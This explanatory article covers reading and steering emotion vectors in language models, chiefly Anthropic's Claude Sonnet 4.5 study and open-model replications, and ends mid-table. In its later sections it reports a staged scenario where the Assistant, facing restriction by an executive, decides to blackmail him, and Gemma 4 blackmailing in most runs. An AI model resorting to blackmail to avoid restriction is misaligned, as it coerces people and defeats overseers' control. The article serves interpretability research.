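# Reading and writing a language model's internal emotional state

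## What is read, what is written, and what "real" could mean

Reading a language model's emotional state means estimating which emotion is active from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Writing one means changing those numbers so that the model continues as if a different emotion were active. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did both in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. Whether such a reading shows a real emotional state depends on what "real" means, and the word can stand for at least four different claims. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

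### From text to hidden states and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer takes the current list for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state may have a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

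In symbols, if $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $m$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately, and $a$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens' hidden states, and adds the sum to the current token's hidden state. This way, a "her" late in a story can pick up information the model computed several paragraphs earlier about the woman it refers to.

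After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state of the final token with an output vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{\,h \cdot u_y}}{\sum_z e^{\,h \cdot u_z}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Only the text so far and what the model has computed about each of its tokens carry over from one step to the next. This matters for any claim that a model is "in" a state.

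### Why one vector can read and write

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and that space has directions. The idea that a direction might stand for a concept comes from work on word embeddings. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 2013 finding that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Roughly the same direction therefore leads from a male word to its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the hidden states of neural networks.

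There are good reasons to expect a language model to represent concepts as directions. Layers read from the residual stream through linear operations, which are sets of dot products, and the final step is a dot product as well. Every later layer can therefore directly use a concept that lies along a direction. A space of $d$ dimensions also has vastly more than $d$ directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, although only $d$ can be exactly so. This lets a model keep many concepts apart with little crosstalk.

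*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can also pick up other things that happen to occur in them. If most of the sad stories in a sample take place in hospitals, the "sadness" vector will partly represent hospitals.

Suppose a researcher has a vector $v$ for fear, scaled to length 1. To read, she takes the dot product $s = h \cdot v$, which measures how far the hidden state extends in the fear direction. With $h = (2, -1, 3)$ and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the score is $1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6$. To write, she adds a multiple of the same vector:

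$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' \cdot v = s + \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the hidden state becomes $(3.2, -1, 4.6)$ and the score becomes 5.6. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to $v$ doesn't change. Computing the score is called probing, and adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state is called steering. A shift of 2 may be huge in one model and trivial in another, so Sofroniew and colleagues state steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state at the layer being steered.

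If she writes at the last layer, the effect on the next word follows from the softmax formula (leaving aside a rescaling that real models apply first). The score of each token $y$ changes by $\alpha\, v \cdot u_y$, so the odds of $y$ against another token $z$ are multiplied by $e^{\alpha\, v \cdot (u_y - u_z)}$. Words whose output vectors lie along the fear direction become more likely. There is no such formula for earlier layers, because the layers after them process the altered state in nonlinear ways, and she has to run the model to see the effect. Lee and colleagues report that for sentiment, both probing and steering work best in the middle of the network. The best-known mathematical arguments for linear representations cover only the last layer, so the case for them in the middle layers is empirical.

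Researchers also have to test concept by concept whether a model represents something as a direction. The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent everything they use this way, is false. Several models lay out the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is close to impossible to refute, so it gives no reason to expect a direction for fear or joy in a particular model. The result also depends on which concept researchers test for. Lee and colleagues cite a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms the experimenters had not tried first. A probe for "this character is afraid" could fail in the same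 way if the model instead represents a related concept, such as whether fear matters to the next sentence.

A subtler problem is whether reading and writing use the same vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though both are stored as arrays of numbers. If we re-describe all hidden states by doubling their first number, a steering vector's first entry must also double, because the vector is added to the hidden state, while a probe's first entry must halve to return the same score. In general, if $h$ becomes $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. The two coincide only after we choose how to measure length and angle in the space. Using one array for both jobs is legitimate but relies on that extra assumption, so a vector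 that reads fear well must still be tested as a way of writing fear. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) is less strict about practice, arguing that steering needs only some place in the network where an addition has predictable effects, even if linearity is approximate or local. Both positions can be right, since the first concerns what a claim about representation means and the second concerns what works in practice.

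### Decoder and encoder

Here, the hidden state is the code and the emotion is the message. A decoder, or readout, takes a hidden state and returns a score, label, or sentence about emotion. An encoder, or write-in, takes a chosen emotion and returns numbers to add to a hidden state.

Papers on autoencoders use the same two words the other way round. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that converts an input into another form and one that rebuilds the input from that form. In these papers, the input is the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its "encoder" finds the entries, so it is the half you would use for reading. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*,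 has an activation verbalizer that describes a hidden state in words and an activation reconstructor that turns the words back into numbers. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical examination of the method on the Alignment Forum, calls the verbalizer the "encoder" and the reconstructor the "decoder". Models such as GPT-3 are also called "decoder-only transformers", but that name comes from the history of machine translation and is unrelated to emotion.

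### Why there should be emotions to find

In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes choices that a calm one would not. Sofroniew and colleagues reason that some internal representation of emotional states is therefore likely to help with prediction. They acknowledge that the same argument applies equally to hunger or fatigue. The likely usefulness of emotion representations is a reason to look for them, but it doesn't show that any given model has them.

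It also leaves open why such representations should have anything to do with a chat assistant. One answer is that the assistant is itself a character that the model writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view and credits it to several earlier writers. On this view, pretraining produces something like an author, able to continue the words of any sort of person, and post-training (the later phase, which turns the model into a product) settles which person it writes in the assistant's turns. The paper calls this character "the Assistant" and distinguishes it from the network that writes it. When a pretrained model was asked to continue a story about a man whose former colleague wants a reference for a job the man also wants, it had him write a lukewarm one, which makes sense only given what he wants. On the persona view, the model produces the Assistant's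 replies in much the same way. Developers cannot specify the Assistant's conduct for every situation, and where they have not, the model falls back on what it has learned about people. The plain-language summary of Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

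Some of the evidence for this view is behavioural. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicked text while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did, which is hard to explain as something its developers rewarded. Marks and colleagues also say they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage emotional language, though outsiders cannot check this. The evidence from inside the networks is stronger. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a model before post-training typically still work on it afterwards, which suggests that the model keeps its concepts. Some directions in a model's hidden states are active when it processes examples of people being sarcastic or sycophantic, and when researchers add these directions to the hidden states, the Assistant behaves the same way.

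Researchers do not yet know how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, and at the other, it is a neutral simulation engine with the Assistant running inside it. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know where current models fall, and Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and heavier post-training will make future models less like personas. Either way, the network keeps track of many people's feelings, as an author does, so a fear signal in the hidden states might belong to the Assistant, the user, or somebody in a story.

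### Four claims a readout might support

If a readout for fear rises while a chat model processes a message, this might show that the text concerns fear, that fear is shaping the model's next words, that the Assistant is in a lasting state of fear, or that something feels afraid. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The easiest claim to establish is that the readout detects when a text is about fear. Researchers can run it on passages whose emotion is already known and check that it sorts them correctly. Preferably, some passages should describe a frightening situation without using the usual words for fear, because otherwise the readout may only be detecting those words. But a model can process text about fear without writing fearfully, as when it summarises an encyclopaedia entry on phobias in calm prose.

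Whether fear shapes the coming words is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues call an emotion concept "operative" at a token when it is relevant to processing the present text and predicting what follows. If a readout taken just before a reply predicts the reply's tone, that is some evidence of influence, but both might depend on a third factor. Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden state along the fear direction, without changing the text, and checking whether the output changes as fear would change it. The term "functional emotion" also implies this kind of influence. It means a pattern of expression and behaviour that is modelled on that of a person under an emotion and driven by internal representations of the emotion concept. A stock "I'm happy to help" is not a functional emotion if nothing related to happiness inside the model helped produce it.

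To show a lasting state, the readout would also have to follow one character's emotion over many tokens, even while the character discusses the weather or hides what it feels, and ignore everyone else's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity of this kind for the Assistant. A model could still have a lasting disposition without such activity, because attention lets it retrieve relevant facts when they matter if they are stored in the hidden states of earlier tokens. A disposition stored this way would affect behaviour but leave no trace at the current token between uses.

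Neither of these last two claims can be checked against a known correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face the same problem when they try to read whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because the suspicion can't be observed. They build inputs that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker and see whether the readout changes accordingly. The same method can be applied to fear, but it relies on someone's judgement about which inputs should be frightening.

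None of these methods tests whether a model feels anything. They read numbers from inside a model, write numbers into it, and compare outputs. Connecting those measurements to experience would require a theory that ties experience to something measurable. The emotion study offers no such theory, and Anthropic states that its results do not show whether language models feel anything. The model's own statements can't settle the question either. A Claude model running a vending-machine business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network drawing on the many humans in its training text, and a sentence about being afraid could have the same origin.

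## Building a readout from the hidden layers

A widely used readout for an emotion is a difference between averages. To get one for fear, a researcher averages the model's hidden states over text in which somebody is afraid, then subtracts the average over text that covers many emotions. The result is a direction from emotional text in general towards fear. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and most steps in their method are meant to keep things other than emotion out of the difference.

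### The recipe

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote paragraph-long stories in which a character feels a given emotion, using a list of 171 emotion words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For every emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. Fear and joy have as many hospital stories as sadness does, so the sadness vector can't include the topic of hospitals. Claude was also told not to use the emotion word in the story, so the vectors can't rely on it.

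Sofroniew and colleagues inspected a sample of the stories by hand but did not publish the full set. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated a new set of the same size from the published prompt and read 300 of the stories. The intended emotion was clear in 298 of them, and none contained the banned word. Stories written to order may still show emotions in a stereotyped way, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge.

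Next, they recorded the hidden states for each story at every layer and averaged them over tokens, starting at the 50th. By then, the character's emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} m_j$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being fiction and having a character who feels something.

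Some differences unrelated to emotion survive this. To find them, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded hidden states on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took as many of these directions $u_k$ as they needed to cover 50% of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

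$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot u_k)\, u_k$$

The reasoning is that a direction that varies a lot in text without emotion probably tracks something other than emotion. The 50% threshold is a judgement call, but the choice doesn't seem to matter much. The step reduced some of the fluctuation between tokens, and the qualitative findings held without it.

An example with three numbers per hidden state and three emotions shows what the steps do. Say the average states are (3, 1, 2) for afraid, (1, 3, 2) for calm and (2, 2, 5) for sad, and the third number varies widely in neutral text, perhaps because it tracks how formal the writing is. The mean over the emotions is (2, 2, 3). Subtracting it from the afraid average leaves (1, −1, −1), and removing the third number leaves (1, −1, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.71, −0.71, 0). A new hidden state of (4, 1, 7) then has a fear score of

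$$\frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.1$$

The average afraid story scores 1.4 and the average calm one −1.4, so the new text is more fearful than a typical frightening story. Skipping steps would have given a different answer (all vectors here have length 1):

| Vectors used to score (4, 1, 7) | Afraid | Calm | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 7.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Mean over emotions subtracted | −2.3 | −5.8 | 7.0 |
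| Neutral direction also removed | 2.1 | −2.1 | no vector left |

With raw averages, every emotion scores high because each average contains the material they all share. Sadness scores highest until the last step, but only because the new text is formal. In the last cell, the clean-up has deleted sadness, because sadness differed from the other emotions only in the third number, which the clean-up removes. In a real model, the clean-up can likewise remove part of an emotion's signal if that part lies along a direction that varies in neutral text.

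### Choosing the layer and the token

Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two thirds of the way through the model. Earlier layers mostly reflect the words themselves. When a user writes about not feeling an emotion, the reading at the emotion word is roughly the same in the early layers as if the user did feel it, and it falls to near zero only in later layers. In another test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is either a safe 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The "terrified" score is higher for the larger dose, but only in the later layers, which have combined the number with the rest of the message.

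Hollowell ran the recipe on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers and public weights, and found a fairly abrupt change about halfway through the layers. The similarities among the 171 vectors shifted between layers 22 and 26, then stayed almost the same from layer 27 to layer 40. A typical emotion vector's own emotion word ranked around 23,700th among the model's 256,000 tokens at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23.

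In smaller models, the best layer may be nearer the middle. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured how well 20 emotion vectors separate by taking the cosine similarity of each pair. This is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. In SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.36 at the halfway point, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. The emotions were therefore almost indistinguishable at the first and last of these points.

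The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. The recipe averages over a whole story, but to anticipate a chat model's reply, a researcher needs a reading from just before the reply begins. Sofroniew and colleagues use the colon after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply. Across eight test prompts, scores at the colon correlated with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the reply at r = 0.87. (An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation was only 0.59 for scores at the punctuation mark ending the user's message.

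A reading taken at the last token also depends on what the model is about to do. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell six emotions apart from the last token's hidden state. When Llama-3.1-8B processed tweets without any instruction, accuracy peaked at 57%. When they told the model to identify the emotion, accuracy reached 81% in the later layers, but a longer wording of the same instruction brought it back down to 58%. On text written by a language model, the classifiers reached 97% with no instruction. Generated stories may therefore be much easier to classify than what people write, which is a concern for any recipe based on them.

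### Scoring new text

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their vectors over a large collection of documents and chats, and each vector's highest-scoring passages matched its emotion. They also compared each vector with the output vectors of the vocabulary. The "desperate" vector favours tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", while the "sad" vector favours "grief" and "lonely". They then wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, for example from somebody whose dog died that morning, and measured the scores at the colon before the Assistant's reply. The expected emotion generally scored high. The "loving" score rose for all 12, including the one about a break-in, presumably because the Assistant was about to write something caring.

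When Hollowell tested the same 12 messages on Gemma, the highest-scoring vector was never the right one, because some vectors score high on almost any text. After correcting for each vector's typical score, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 for every message. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success, because the correction was introduced only after the original test failed. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, which is the weaker position. Even so, it is safer to compare a vector's score on one text with its scores on other texts than with other vectors' scores on the same text.

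The problem may also affect a check in *Gemotions*, a self-published replication on Gemma 4 31B, a newer, instruction-tuned Google model. *Gemotions* scored 5,000 samples from the Pile, a general text collection, and 5,000 from a set of chat logs. The top five emotions were the same in both, starting with "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate". *Gemotions* counts this agreement as validation, but two such different collections should not have nearly identical emotional profiles. Vectors that score high on all text would explain the agreement at least as well.

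Readings at single tokens are less reliable than readings over passages. Hollowell found the token where each Gemma vector scored highest across 47,274 documents, and 53% of these peaks fell on numerals, punctuation, blank space or function words. The figure for random directions was 66%, so emotion vectors do only slightly better than chance. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for somebody's name. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The surrounding passages fit the emotion more often than the peak tokens did, so an average over a sentence or two is a better guide than the highest-scoring token.

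### The map of emotions, and why it proves little

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors themselves. The first component accounts for about 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 15% and separates agitated or playful emotions from quiet ones. Psychologists call these dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). A 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian includes human ratings for 45 of the 171 words. Positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66.

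The authors present this map only as a sanity check, not as evidence that the model has something like human emotions. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might produce a similar map. Stories about grief and sadness share a lot of vocabulary, so their averages would be close together even if the model did little more than register which words occur. A scrambled map would have been a sign that the extraction had gone wrong, but an orderly map doesn't show that the model uses these directions for anything.

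Hollowell tested this expectation by applying the recipe to Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96, and the first component correlated with human valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. A good part of the map therefore comes from vocabulary. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings but 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers must build most of that structure.

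### Classifiers, sparse autoencoders and the choice of text

Instead of subtracting averages, a researcher can train a classifier. Logistic regression, the usual choice, looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$P(\text{afraid} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for frightened text and low for the rest. A classifier can be more accurate than a mean difference because it also uses the way hidden states scatter around their averages. Suppose fear raises the first number of the hidden state, and the first and second numbers share some noise that has nothing to do with fear. The classifier will learn to subtract the second number, because this cancels the noise. That makes it a better readout, but a poor way of writing fear in, since adding $w$ would also lower a number that fear leaves alone.

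This extra freedom makes it easier to fit accidents of the training set. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues to distinguish 15 emotions, including emotions that the speaker hides or has no occasion to express. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues of the same kinds ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. Testing on held-out dialogues from the same generator had not revealed this problem.

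The choice seems to matter less for mapping emotions relative to one another. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them, since similar emotions are harder to tell apart. Their main findings stayed the same when they used cosine distances between plain averages instead.

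A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without emotion labels, so it might find a distinction that no researcher thought to list. But someone then has to work out which entries correspond to which emotions, and fear might be split over several entries or mixed with something else in one. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of all three methods for emotions on one model. Jeong's methodological comparison does not provide one, because its own vectors are mean differences, and so are Claude's emotion vectors, which it wrongly describes as sparse autoencoder features.

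Jeong compares emotion vectors taken from text the model writes with vectors taken from text it reads. In the first condition, the model writes ten stories per emotion, and Jeong takes the hidden state halfway through each. In the second, it processes three ready-made passages per emotion, and Jeong takes the hidden state at the end. The vectors from self-written stories were better separated in all seven models tested both ways, with average cosines of 0.36 to 0.63 compared with 0.60 to 0.67. However, the two conditions also differ in the number of texts and the token position. A model writing a sad story on request can also still attend to the request, so some of the advantage may come from the word "sad" in the prompt.

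Jeong also found that no pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any small model, and concludes that the Anthropic method does not scale down. But Jeong subtracted the average over neutral text, while the Anthropic recipe subtracts the average over emotions. If neutral text averaged (0, 0, 2) in the three-number example, afraid would become (3, 1, 0) and calm would become (1, 3, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. Under the Anthropic recipe, the two point in exactly opposite directions. Vectors measured from their own mean add up to zero, so some of them have to point away from others. This doesn't apply to vectors measured from neutral text, which all share a component for being emotional at all. The lack of negative cosines therefore doesn't show that small models fail to organise emotions by valence.

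### What holds up in open models

The first component also tracks valence outside Claude. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that it covered 26.7% of the variance, almost the same share as in Claude, and had a correlation of 0.72 with human valence ratings. With only 45 words, the difference from Claude's 0.81 could be chance. Hollowell used a base model, with no post-training, so the structure doesn't depend on training a model to play an assistant. In *Gemotions*, which used 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini, a valence-like component came first at all 11 layers tested, with 32 to 39% of the variance. The vectors for "disturbed" and "smug" had a cosine of −0.80.

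The pattern also appears when models process text written by people. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) extracted the main directions of variation from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral, using neutral sentences that a previous project had rewritten to express different emotions. They then tested eight datasets written by people, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries. The average state for an emotion in these datasets pointed in much the same direction as in the rewritten sentences, with average cosines between 0.83 and 0.94. Linear probes were much less reliable on individual texts, where they identified the right emotion in roughly 40 to 47% of cases, which is above chance but far from dependable. The distances between emotions did not always carry over from the rewritten sentences, and about half of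 the layers in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 distorted them badly.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that vectors extracted from one dataset worked nearly as well on another, though they tested this on the easier task of deciding which of two texts expresses a given emotion.

Arousal has held up less well. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 is close to Claude's 0.66, but Hollowell declines to call it a replication because the correlation depends on the number of emotions and on the layer. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and before layer 27 the correlation changed sign from layer to layer. The second component in *Gemotions* runs from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, which isn't quite arousal. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reichman and colleagues see a resemblance to arousal only in the fourth component, and they judged this by looking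 at the order of nine emotions.

The stories seem to be part of the reason. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), by van der Ben and colleagues, tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on stories written by both models. According to Hollowell's summary, the correlation with human arousal peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 on one set of stories and at 0.41 to 0.45 on the other. A reported arousal axis therefore partly reflects the text given to the model.

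Choi and Weber's study includes the largest of the open models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but it can't settle the question about arousal. They asked the model to label Reddit comments with one of 28 categories and kept the hidden states from the 21% it labelled correctly. From these, they drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer and rotated and scaled it to fit human valence and arousal ratings. In 34 of 80 layers, the map fit the ratings better than maps with shuffled labels did, compared with about four layers expected by chance. The same was true in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. But the test scores both dimensions together, so a strong valence axis could account for much of the fit.

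Several of these projects also tried writing emotions into the models. Jeong added emotion vectors at every layer of nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and an independent emotion classifier detected the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, the smallest, raising the strength of a "calm" vector from 0.01 to 0.02 of the hidden state's length cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.95 to 0.04. The highest usable strength varied by model. At 0.05, GPT-2 still wrote coherent text, but the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models repeated themselves, and Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 became incoherent, with Qwen sometimes switching to Chinese.

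For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift the hidden states, and then asked the model which emotion a text expressed. In English, the share of answers naming the target emotion rose from 9% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from about 10% to 91% in the other two models. This shows that shifting the hidden states can change the model's judgement of a text. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's own writing would take on the emotion, because they had trained the networks to produce exactly this answer.

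*Gemotions* attempted the most ambitious test, repeating Anthropic's experiment on whether emotion vectors change how often a model resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario. Gemma 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 of 100 runs without steering, 89 with desperation added, 91 with calm subtracted, and 82 with calm added. *Gemotions* presents these results as evidence of causal influence, but chance could plausibly account for all the differences, since a simple test on even the widest gap, 82 against 91, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

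## Whose emotion the readout shows, and for how long

The "desperate" vector can respond to another character's desperation as well as the Assistant's. In a staged scenario that Anthropic uses to test whether Claude will resort to blackmail, the vector's score jumps when the model reads an email from Kyle, an executive who is begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. The Assistant has not written anything yet, and the desperation is Kyle's. The score is high again later in the transcript, this time for the Assistant's own desperation, when it reasons that it has seven minutes before Kyle restricts its capabilities and decides to threaten him.

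This mix-up would be common in unsorted data. Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their vectors over transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, a phase of post-training that rewards the model for doing tasks well. Most of the high scores came from passages where the task called for emotional writing, such as role-play, or where the model was reading emotional material in the prompt. Only some seemed to reflect the Assistant's own reaction. For example, the "panicked" score was high when the Assistant found that a user account it had to edit did not exist.

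### The user's emotion and the Assistant's

A proud parent usually gets a warm reply, so a high "happy" score just before the reply could reflect either the parent's emotion or the Assistant's. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose tone the Assistant would mostly not be expected to share. In one, the user is sure that several weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. In another, the user has put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The researchers measured the scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", and the two sets correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" score was higher at the colon in all eight cases.

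On the same eight messages, the reading at the colon predicted the reply's scores better than the reading from the user's message did (r = 0.87 against 0.59). So the reading at the colon mostly concerns the reply, although the model hasn't written any of it yet.

These figures come from only eight prompts and 20-token replies, and the three correlations don't seem consistent with each other. If they all described the same scores, the two readings together would predict the reply's scores almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. They may cover different sets of emotions. Hollowell also found that some vectors score high on almost any text. If that is true here, pooling the scores of many vectors would raise both the 0.87 and the 0.59, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone.

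The same split appears in longer transcripts. In one, a user writes a gushing message full of exclamation marks and the Assistant answers warmly. The "happy" score is high in both turns, but the "calm" score is close to zero throughout the user's message and rises at the colon and in the reply.

Even in the user's turn, a score doesn't always reflect the user's emotion. In the Tylenol test, the larger dose raised the "terrified" score on the words of a user who said he felt great.

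### What changes with depth

The layer also affects whose emotion a reading shows, because only the later layers reflect what the text as a whole implies. When a user writes about not feeling an emotion, early-layer readings at the emotion word don't reflect the "not", but by the end of the statement they differ from readings of the same statement without it. At the colon, however, both the emotion and the difference between the two versions appear only in the later layers.

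Another test varied one word at the start of a longer message. A user writes that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in identical words. At "hard" or "good", the "happy" scores differ most in the early layers. Over the description of the party, the early layers show hardly any difference, while the late layers keep a small one. Since the description is the same in both versions, that difference must come from the earlier context. It becomes large at the colon just before the reply, when the model is about to either celebrate with a thriving couple or advise a struggling one.

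Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another, followed by a statement that refers to both. The score for each emotion is high at the words that express it, from the early layers onwards. But when a later "her" refers to a calm friend, the "calm" score at "her" starts low and rises in the later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stays low. The word "her" has no emotional content of its own, so the model must have retrieved the friend's emotion from the earlier text.

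The researchers conclude that these scores are local, meaning that they track the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the next one. The scores switch from person to person as the text does. A high score in the network's later layers is therefore evidence about the next few words, and only indirectly about anyone's mood.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

While one person in a conversation speaks, the model still has to keep track of how the other feels. To find out where it does so, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned to each at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then computed emotion vectors in four ways, depending on whose emotion they sorted the dialogues by and whose turns the hidden states came from:

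| Hidden states from | Sorted by the human's emotion | Sorted by the Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For any given emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones. The model can therefore represent an angry user and a calm Assistant at the same token without the two interfering much. The original vectors, built from stories, are closer to the present-speaker ones, so a low anger score from them during the Assistant's turn is little evidence of whether the user is angry.

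The directions represent the emotions of roles in a conversation rather than those of the Assistant or the user specifically. The researchers got nearly the same directions when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogues as stories told by the Assistant. This fits the persona view, in which the Assistant is one character among many. The researchers can't rule out that their method missed a separate representation of the Assistant's emotions, and it is disputed whether a direction for pain is such a representation.

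The other-speaker vectors seem to include the speaker's response to the other person as well as that person's emotion. The researchers added vectors of both kinds to the hidden states while Claude answered "Hi, Claude." The present-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude plead for help, while the other-speaker vector made it tell the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vector for "angry" made it apologize. The effect was clear for only about half of the 12 emotions tested. For example, the other-speaker vector for "surprised" made Claude introduce itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

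For each of six emotions with clear effects, the researchers looked for the present-speaker vectors most similar to the other-speaker vector. For an angry other speaker, these were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of about 0.35. For a nervous one, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Over the full set of emotions, high arousal in one speaker went with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), but valence showed no such relation. These patterns could partly reflect the dialogues, because a model may write an angry human and a jubilant assistant less convincingly than an angry human and an apologetic assistant.

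### The search for a lasting state

None of these readouts follows one character's emotion through a whole conversation. The 15-emotion classifier that Sofroniew and colleagues trained on dialogues was an attempt to build one that would. Each dialogue opens with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and the researchers varied how that state relates to what the character goes on to say. On held-out dialogues, the accuracy for each kind was:

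| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
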